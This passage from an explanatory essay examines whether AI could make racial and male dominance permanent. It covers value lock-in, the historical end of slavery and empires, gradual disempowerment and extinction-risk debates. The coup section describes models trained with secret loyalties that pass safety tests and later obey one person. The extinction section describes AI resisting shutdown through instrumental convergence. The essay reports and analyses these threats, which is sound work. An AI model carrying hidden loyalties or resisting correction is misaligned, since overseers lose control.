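This argument is strong against models that favour one group, but it doesn't justify every policy it is used to support. Using a model that marks down white men already violates the rule against disparate treatment, so stopping it doesn't require abolishing disparate impact rules. The newest models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed almost no racial gap, which suggests that developers can correct an overcorrection. The Justice Department's claim that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results" is also too broad. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed a health care program to predict illness instead of cost, it selected more Black patients and served its purpose better.

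### The case that equal treatment isn't enough

Others reply that a neutral rule can preserve the effects of earlier discrimination. Suppose a job requires five years' experience, and past employers' prejudice means that 60 per cent of white applicants have it but only 40 per cent of equally able Black applicants do. A model that applies the rule and ignores race will pass applicants at those same rates. The people it passes then gain a sixth year of experience, while many of those it rejects fall further behind.

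The best argument for keeping disparate-impact law is the case where an employer requires experience that earlier discrimination kept many Black applicants from getting. A ban on disparate treatment wouldn't cover this. But the employer may really need someone with experience and didn't cause the shortage of experienced Black applicants. Favouring Black applicants outright would also disadvantage white applicants who had no part in the earlier discrimination, including poor ones.

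Part of the conflict disappears if the employer can find a better requirement, perhaps a work sample that predicts performance as well as years of experience do and excludes fewer good Black candidates. Emily Black and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently, and that companies should have a duty to look for the least discriminatory one. That search is much easier with software than with recruiters. Even the June opinion allows for such an alternative, though it requires the rejected applicant, who usually has no access to the model, to find it.

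### The case for not building some systems

Abolitionist writers think both sides are too quick to assume the system should exist. Earl (2021), in *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, takes the idea of abolition from the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, for whom it means dismantling institutions such as prisons and building something better in their place. Earl argues that technologies such as predictive policing, algorithmic sentencing and surveillance reinforce racial oppression.

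The argument is strongest where a system does harm by working properly, as face recognition did in Sanmenxia. No fairness measure would fix that, because the harm comes from what the system is for. Legislators already accept this reasoning in some cases. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, including predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

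The case for banning such software is weaker where people would make the same decision without it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of New York bail cases, an algorithm could have jailed far fewer people while reducing racial disparities. A ban might therefore leave more Black defendants in jail if judges decided alone. An abolitionist could answer that a state can instead shrink its jails directly, as Illinois tried to do by ending cash bail in 2023.

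Earl also asks who pays for the alternatives. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, won about $15 million for computing research in 2020. By his count, half came from military grants for biometrics and cyber defence, and 1 per cent went to research on online abuse of Black people. He wants historically Black universities to teach students to decide what should not be built, and to develop tools that let communities audit software themselves.

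Feminist and decolonial writers make related proposals about who controls data and AI systems. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein describe how María Salguero began mapping killings of women in Mexico from news reports because official records were inadequate. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac compare parts of the AI industry to colonial extraction and want the people a system affects to help design it.

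Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to begin building its own speech recognition. It keeps control of the recordings so that others can't use them without benefiting Māori. This approach suits tools that a community wants and can afford to build, but it offers much less protection against tools that an employer or a police force has bought.

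## Whether domination could become permanent

The argument's sixth premise is that sufficiently powerful AI would close the routes by which people have overturned hierarchies before. In the strongest version of the concern, domination would become nearly permanent, a state called lock-in. The similarly named value-lock is a delay in which language technology keeps older, less inclusive views in circulation after society has moved on. Researchers can look for value-lock in the models people use today, whereas lock-in is a prediction about more powerful AI.

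### When models lag behind society

In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues described value-lock, in which a language model can keep reproducing older views after society has changed. Social movements change how people write about the world, and a model can learn the change only from text written afterwards. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote or updated articles about earlier shootings, connecting them to the new ones. A model trained before then would have learned from less complete coverage. Even a new model might learn a distorted account, because news organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones.

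Suppose an archive holds 20 years of text and grows by the same amount each year, and then a movement changes how everyone writes. After five years, the new style makes up 20 per cent of the archive (5 of 25 years). It takes 20 years to reach half. The real delay is probably shorter, because people write more online each year and developers can give recent text more weight.

In 2021 Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to fully retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. That prediction has not held up well. Developers now release new models several times a year, many chatbots can search the web, and post-training can change a model's answers even when the text it was first trained on stays the same.

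A delay also preserves earlier values, whether good or bad. If a country turned against racial equality, models trained on its older text would keep egalitarian views in circulation for a while. Value-lock can prolong an inequality but can't make it permanent.

### How an institution could keep its values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make a much bigger claim. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, they argue, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem was about beliefs that nobody meant to fix, but this argument is mainly about a deliberate use of power. The institution would have to do three things:

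1. Preserve its values without losing any information.
2. Run on AI that carries out those values and doesn't drift away from them.
3. Prevent anyone else from disrupting it.

Writing is a poor way to preserve values because no text covers every new situation. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a technology they never saw. An institution could instead store a mind, either an AI that understands its founders' wishes or a digital copy of a human brain, and consult it whenever a new question came up. Keeping several copies protects against errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance, p, of containing an error, and the institution trusts the majority of three copies, the chance of a mistake is

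3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. A fire or an earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

Carrying out the values is harder, because an AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly restoring systems to an earlier, tested version. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the facts to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. If an idea could still change the system's values, a very cautious institution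 could forbid anyone to pursue it, even if that meant halting philosophy or technology.

To prevent disruption, the institution would need uncontested military and economic power from the start. It could then use AI for every essential job and to watch everybody else. In 2022, computing power probably similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having an AI watch one person constantly would have cost roughly $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. By 2032, the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

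Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution they couldn't later change. Finnveden and colleagues are also less certain that an AI's values would stay stable than that the institution could store information or fend off rivals.

*What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. MacAskill isn't confident that this lock-in will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to deserve serious work. One reason is what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", where a government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40, and so on.

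Whether a regime could become permanent depends on how fast its risk of collapse falls. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of collapse in every period has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, and it will almost certainly collapse eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing.

Critics doubt that society's values will become fixed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes MacAskill's pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He adds that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world either, since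 many immortal powers could keep competing.

Restoring an AI to an earlier version might undo changes in its values, whereas a city can't replace its residents with exact copies of its founders. Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution, and MacAskill expects very fast AI progress to turn one country's small lead into a decisive one. If several powers kept pace with each other, none could lock in its values worldwide, though each might do so at home.

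### Why past regimes didn't last

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have unsettled governments in the past, and argue that AI could remove all of them.

| What unsettled governments | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One power, or one alliance, dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | A dictator's successor has different views | AI doesn't age, and better medicine might stop people ageing |
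| Technological and social change | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Nothing major remains to invent, or one side is too far ahead for inventions to matter |
| Rebellion | Soldiers refuse to defend a government | AI replaces the soldiers |

It is uncertain how much death helps to prevent permanent domination. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks changes of leader were the main cause of changes in communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. They also cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Death may matter more for the attitudes of a whole society. MacAskill suggests that moral progress might depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views, and that people could stop views from changing in this way by designing their successors, human or artificial,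 to agree with them.

The list covers governments, but racial and gender hierarchies have survived many changes of government. Three hierarchies that people overturned, at least in law, are a better test.

### The abolition of slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in its colonies. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy points out that slavery was still lucrative, so a lack of profit doesn't explain why it ended. He describes how a small group of London activists began a campaign in the late 1780s that soon produced petitions from across the country and a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved people. The campaign stalled during the backlash against the French Revolution, then recovered because activists persisted and enslaved people kept resisting.

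MacAskill treats abolition as evidence that moral change can depend on a few committed people, such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this account leaves out revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. The omission is serious, because enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their owners and won independence in 1804, Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million, and the United States ended slavery only after a civil war in which about 180,000 Black men fought for the Union army.

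Social change, rebellion and foreign intervention all helped end slavery, and the British navy suppressed other countries' slave trading. Because rulers needed their labour, enslaved people could resist by withholding it. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of them stopped work and rebelled in December 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for abolition. W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), described the mass flight from Southern plantations during the Civil War as a general strike. But the demand for labour was also the reason for slavery. Machines that did all the work would remove both the motive for enslaving people and people's power to strike.

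Removing that motive wouldn't necessarily make people safe. Settlers in North America often wanted Indigenous people's land more than their labour, and drove them off it.

### Votes for workers and for women

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. A government could instead promise the poor money, but it could stop paying once the threat passed. Giving them the vote made the promise harder to break. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested this argument on Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a sign of how threatened each government felt, and found robust evidence that the threat encouraged reform. A government that could use AI to stop a revolt before it began would have much less reason to make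 such a concession.

Women won the vote in a different way from poorer men. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of voting reforms around the world, the political scientist Adam Przeworski concluded that poorer men won the vote by fighting for it, and that those men's parties and rival parties then treated women's suffrage as a way to win elections. Przeworski notes that Acemoglu and Robinson didn't intend their model to apply to women.

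Many people have believed that women earned the vote through their work in the First World War. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the war, feminist historians criticised this view for playing down the suffrage movements' earlier struggle. The American timing fits both accounts. As the economist Arnsbarger notes, the House of Representatives rejected a women's suffrage amendment in January 1915, and Congress passed one in June 1919. But New York had given women the vote in 1917, which gave politicians there an electoral reason to support them. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a major war.

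Military service has weaker support as a general explanation for extending the vote than people often assume. The size of a country's armed forces never mattered in Przeworski's analysis, though Aidt and Jensen did find some evidence that war led to reform. Votes for women seem to have depended more on parties competing for power. That competition could still help women gain the vote even if governments no longer needed their labour, as long as elections still decided who governed.

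Hierarchies of race and gender fell at different times. Arnsbarger points out that racial barriers to voting limited the Nineteenth Amendment's effect. In much of the South, Black women could not vote in practice until the 1960s.

### The end of the European empires

Colonial rule depended heavily on the people it dominated. Local clerks, police officers and soldiers did most of the work of governing, and many colonies paid for their own occupation through taxes. India raised an army of about 2.5 million people in the Second World War, as Srinath Raghavan describes in *India's War* (2016). In February 1946, some 20,000 sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. Historians disagree about how much this hastened independence the following year, but Britain could no longer count on Indian forces to keep India under its control.

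Portugal's own army ended its empire. After 13 years of war in Africa, junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in April 1974, and all of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. An army of obedient machines would not have tired of the war and overthrown the government.

Foreign intervention was also an important cause of decolonisation. Japan's victories broke European control of much of South-East Asia in 1942, and American financial pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt in 1956. A colonial power that needed no local soldiers would still have faced these pressures. So AI could weaken one of the main causes of decolonisation, the reliance on local soldiers, without removing the others, unless a single power also dominated the world.

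### What governments need from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalises this point. It argues that people influence governments and markets by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't function without people's work and so have to take some account of them. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

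AI could weaken each of these ties without any sudden takeover. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending, and the rest from company profits. A general strike threatens most of its budget. If AI companies' profits supply 80 per cent instead, the same strike threatens only a fifth of it. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance could reveal a protest while people were still planning it.

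Paying everyone an income from AI profits would prevent poverty, but it would also give the government more power over citizens, who would depend on it for money instead of supporting it through their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. There is some evidence that oil wealth affects women in particular. In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), the political scientist Michael Ross argued that oil booms destroy export jobs that often bring women into paid work, such as those in clothing factories, and that women then have less chance to organise and less political influence. Other researchers have challenged his statistics. Oil also need not have this effect. Norway avoided it because it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it became rich from oil.

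Research on protest movements supports the idea that cooperation matters. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Mostly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to higher participation and to soldiers and officials changing sides. Some of it may arise because people choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win. Still, if machines did the soldiers' and officials' jobs, fewer people could change sides.

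*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about people losing influence to AI, not about some people dominating others. But some people could lose influence sooner than others. People who live on wages would lose their bargaining power before owners of AI companies did. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long slowdown would give people time to protect their influence while they still had some.

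### Seizing power without an army

A small group could also take power quickly, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the help of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the troops they relied on didn't storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days.

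Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Someone at an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every safety test and then obeyed that person. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack their opponents.

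A secret loyalty would be much harder to find than the unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions, because the system would behave normally until the coup.

Davidson and colleagues propose that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Human soldiers can check a leader's power by refusing illegal orders. Automating an army need not remove this check, because designers can choose whether to make AI loyal to one leader.

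### Could rapid change prevent lock-in?

Developers have reduced or reversed some measured biases in AI models within three years. This is good evidence against a model's current prejudices lasting forever, and it weakens any argument that infers a permanent hierarchy directly from a biased chatbot.

Rapid change is much weaker evidence against deliberate lock-in. Models change because developers decide to change them, and developers could also decide to stop. An institution that wanted to preserve its values could use its control over a model to undo any change it disliked.

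The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which the values that shape the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill thinks a definition of this kind misses important cases in which rulers could change course but never choose to. Most domination fits his description better, because the people at the top usually could give up their advantages and the people below can't force them to.

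### Could people lock in equality instead?

The technical argument applies to egalitarian values as much as to racist or sexist ones. An institution could preserve a ban on slavery as reliably as slavery itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic human rights this way, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over later. MacAskill speculates that the American founders' liberal values could last an extremely long time if the United States built them into its AI.

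But the founders' values also show why freezing even good values is dangerous. The Constitution Madison helped write required the return of people who had escaped slavery, and it left states free to deny women the vote. A faithful copy of Madison from 1787, able to enforce that text forever, would have preserved both. Americans improved the Constitution through a civil war, amendments and long campaigns, and lock-in would prevent those kinds of change.

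A safer institution would protect the ways people change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one that resists every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution might prevent a coup while still allowing voters to extend rights to people its founders overlooked.

Using AI to lock in egalitarian values may be as feasible as using it to lock in oppressive ones, but it may be less likely because of who would most want to do it. MacAskill expects people who become global dictators to be unusually likely to have traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. People who value equality may also hesitate to take away everyone else's power to disagree.

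### Could AI help oppressed people organise?

The abolitionists relied on cheap pamphlets, and AI could give today's movements much more. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use it to draft a complaint. Workers who speak different languages could use its translations to plan a strike together, and campaigners could use it to search thousands of public records for signs of discrimination. If AI is better than professional canvassers at persuading people, it could give a small movement some of the reach of a rich political party.

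Campaigners' opponents would have AI too, and probably more of it. A company can stop a group it dislikes from using its chatbot, but it can't easily take back a model people have downloaded to their own computers. A government can also combine AI with cameras and phone records that campaigners don't have.

Better organisation also helps people most while they can still withhold something others need, because even a perfectly coordinated strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the workers. AI could therefore help oppressed people most before it replaces their labour, and the laws and institutions they win in that period might protect them afterwards.

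### From lock-in to white and male dominance

Lock-in would preserve the dominance of white people or men only if those in control when it became possible either wanted this hierarchy or preserved a distribution of power and wealth that already contained it.

The makeup of the AI industry is only weak evidence that its leaders want white and male dominance. Men hold most of the senior jobs, but a person's sex doesn't determine whether they support equality. Whether domination could become permanent depends on what the people in control value and whether anyone can overrule them.

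The hierarchy could also survive without anyone wanting it, if AI made the existing distribution of wealth permanent. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of American family finances, the median Black family had $44,900 in wealth, about 16 per cent of the median white family's $285,000. The income gap was much smaller. According to the Census Bureau, the median Black household received about 65 per cent as much as the median white one. If AI made wages worthless and people lived on what they owned, the income gap would widen towards the wealth gap. Black families would also lose the main way to catch up, which is to earn and save.

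Most white families would suffer from this as well, because the richest tenth of American households own most of the wealth. A small, mostly white group of owners would dominate, rather than white people in general. Their dominance would also depend on governments choosing not to tax and redistribute the profits, a choice voters could change as long as their votes counted.

Much depends on which country leads in AI. If China led, its rulers would have no reason to preserve white dominance, but they might well preserve Han dominance over groups such as the Uyghurs. They would also be mostly men. All 24 members of the Politburo that the Communist Party chose in 2022 were men. Male dominance could plausibly survive whichever leading power won, but white dominance would last only if a mostly white elite won and then kept its advantages.

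## How the concern relates to fears of extinction

Many researchers and company leaders fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, whereas permanent white and male dominance would leave most people alive. In May 2023 more than 350 of them, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Critics of biased AI had objected to such warnings since at least 2016, and the two groups still disagree about which danger deserves attention.

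### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they can never escape. A racist or sexist dictatorship that lasted forever could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, while one that fell after a century would not be, however much suffering it caused.

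Most of the debate is about extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that the usual argument relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, people ask a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills them because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms.

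Like the real health care program that predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses, the system in this imagined failure successfully pursues the target its designers gave it, but that target isn't what they really wanted. The hospital's program could only pass over sick Black patients for extra care. The fear is that a far more capable system with a bad target could resist correction.

### The two dangers side by side

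| | Racial and male dominance | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | AI copies the patterns of an unequal society, or gives its owners more power over others | AI pursues goals that nobody intended, or someone uses it to cause mass death |
| Who suffers | Mostly people who already have less power | Everyone |
| When | Now, though permanent domination is only a future possibility | In the future, if at all |
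| Evidence | Audits, records and court cases for present harm, but only history and theory for lock-in | Theory, experiments on how models misbehave, and expert opinion |
| Main remedies | Better data and targets, discrimination law, wider control of AI, bans on some uses | Better methods of controlling AI, tests for dangerous abilities, limits on development |

People often compare proven discrimination by AI with speculative extinction. That comparison is fair when deciding what to do about a hiring program this year, but not when weighing the worst outcome of each concern, because nobody has observed AI causing extinction or making a hierarchy permanent. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the classic extinction argument as a series of steps in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethally wrong goals. The argument that AI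 would make white male dominance permanent also has several steps, and the last one also requires AI far more powerful than today's. Someone who rejects the extinction argument only because it is speculative should be just as doubtful about permanent white male dominance.

Opinion surveys offer some guidance on the risk of extinction, though experts have no experience of a comparable event. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely but more damaging than economic and ethical ones, such as financial instability or the loss of privacy.

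At least 99 of the 120 experts were men, so the survey is weak evidence of how a more varied profession would judge these risks. But the voters thought existential catastrophe was more likely than the experts did. Kate Crawford remarked in 2016 that the loudest voices on this danger are affluent white men. That may have been true of the people with a platform, but it isn't a good description of everyone who shares the fear.

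### An AI that obeys its owners perfectly

The two concerns differ most clearly when an AI is perfectly obedient. Suppose a company builds an AI that always understands what its directors want and never pursues a goal of its own. It would not wipe out humanity in pursuit of such a goal, but the directors could still use it to replace most of the staff, identify the workers most likely to organise a protest and find the cheapest way to defeat a new tax on the company's profits. A government could use the same AI to run its police and army without any officer's consent.

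An AI that reliably obeys its directors is a success for someone worried only about AI acting against all of humanity. But it may be worse than an unreliable AI for someone worried about domination, because better control of AI gives more power to whoever controls it, and the directors would hesitate to trust an unreliable AI with so much.

Conversely, an AI could treat people of every race and gender identically, and so pass a paired audit, yet still kill everyone.

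Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a similar split between two research fields. AI safety researchers, who study extinction among other dangers, treat alignment (making AI act on human values) as a problem of control. AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination and other present harms, treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the AI should follow. Roytburg and Miller conclude that a truly safe system must also be just. That is a reasonable definition of "safe", but a developer could still solve the control problem without solving the justice problem.

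One response is to build AI that refuses some of its owners' orders, such as an order to help with a coup. But an AI that can overrule its owners is acting on values other than theirs. If those values are wrong and it refuses to let people change them, the fear of extinction returns. Designers would need an AI that refuses to carry out serious abuses but never resists being corrected or switched off. This might satisfy both camps, if they could agree on which orders count as abuses. The disputes over fairness in hiring suggest they would agree about coups more easily than about discrimination.

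### Why critics call extinction talk a distraction

Crawford argued early, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that hand-wringing over extinction was a distraction from the sexism and racism companies were already building into systems that sort people at work, at home and in court. By 2016, warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences.

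The argument intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Within days, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

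Gebru and colleagues also argued that a letter about "powerful digital minds" puts the blame on the machine instead of the company that chose to build and sell it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' outputs, and they wanted people such as migrants facing automated border controls to have a say. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for ways to tell synthetic media from real media. The two sides disagreed more about why AI needed regulation than about some of the rules.

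In a paper a year later, Gebru and Émile P. Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which wants to enhance people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in these circles, and that the language of safety helps companies avoid responsibility. Cave's history of the concept of intelligence gives some support to the link with eugenics.

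However, a movement's ancestry can't show that its prediction is false. The bundle also combines people who want to build general AI as fast as possible with people who want to stop it. The paper also argues, without relying on history, that a system meant to do everything is unsafe because nobody can design adequate tests for it (summarised in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). An engineer can test an X-ray-reading program on images from every group of patients, but a program with no defined purpose has no equivalent set of test cases. People who fear extinction could use nearly the same argument to demand a pause.

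The literary scholar James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay in *Noema*, that executives serve their own interests when they warn about the technology they are building, because the warnings make them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. He says the warnings also justify huge investments and a race, since each company can say that a less careful rival will win if it slows down. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour, most staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the talk of saving humanity gives way when it threatens profits. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines general AI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

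The charge is plausible for executives, but it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave up his job at Google to speak openly about the danger. Many people who fear extinction would also agree with O'Sullivan about OpenAI, because they worry about companies whose boards can't restrain their chief executives.

A related complaint comes from outside the rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) criticises wealthy countries for making existential risk the top priority, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. It also considers campaigners' descriptions of present harms inadequate for the global South, giving the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was already a serious problem before chatbots.

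### The case for putting extinction first

Bostrom's argument for giving extinction priority is partly arithmetic. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, with each living for about 100 years, then

1 billion people × (1 billion years / 100 years) = 10¹⁶ future lives.

If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing its risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. By that standard, almost no present injustice would matter as much. This is why critics say that longtermism can excuse ignoring people who are suffering now.

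The case for taking extinction risk seriously can rest on people alive today alone. There are about 8 billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent, in expectation, to 80 million deaths. Victims of discrimination would be among the dead, so concern for them is itself a reason to take the risk seriously. Another part of the reasoning is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which answers a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, sums this up in its title.

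The other main argument for giving priority to extinction is that it is irreversible. People have overthrown slavery and colonial rule, with enormous sacrifice, but nobody would be left to undo extinction. Ord therefore thinks that humanity can't rely on learning from its mistakes here. This is a good reason to rank extinction above an inequality that later generations could undo, but not above lock-in, which would also be irreversible.

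Where the next dollar should go depends on what it would change, not just on how many deaths are expected. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 per cent and a $10 million research programme would lower it to 4.999 per cent. The programme would save 80,000 present lives in expectation (0.00001 × 8 billion). If it would instead achieve nothing, the money would do more good enforcing a discrimination law, even if the 5 per cent figure is right. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much such research lowers the risk, so two people can agree on the size of the risk and still reasonably disagree about priorities.

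Some people who put the risk of extinction first have sounded contemptuous of concerns about white and male dominance. Kasirzadeh quotes Hinton saying in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which were not "existentially serious". Under Ord's definition, whether Gebru's concerns are existential depends on whether the harms she describes could become permanent.

### How smaller harms could add up

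Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative view to climate change, where no single car journey does noticeable damage.

An imagined crisis in 2040 shows how this might work. By then, fake media have made people distrust official information, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may be irreversible.

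One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local problem can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but since economies and governments survived it, it does little to support the claim that the world couldn't recover.

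Discrimination also plays only a small part in the scenario. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling by surveillance systems, but the cyberattack, unemployment and loss of trust cause most of the damage. Racist treatment could add to the distrust, since people whom the authorities have wronged have good reason to doubt them in an emergency. This link is plausible but has not been demonstrated. The accumulative view therefore gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about social harms in general, but a weaker reason to care about a biased hiring program.

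A simpler connection is that a stable regime that dominated other people forever would meet Ord's definition even without a collapse, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make such a regime feasible. Still, racism and sexism deserve attention even when they don't threaten civilisation, and a campaigner who required such a threat would have to give up most of the cases in which people have actually been hurt.

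The two views also suggest different kinds of regulation. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risks, regulators in each sector would watch for problems and share what they found. Central controls could prevent a reckless race, but they would leave the most powerful AI with a few governments and companies. Someone worried about domination would want to know who supervised those governments and companies.

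### Does extinction talk really distract people?

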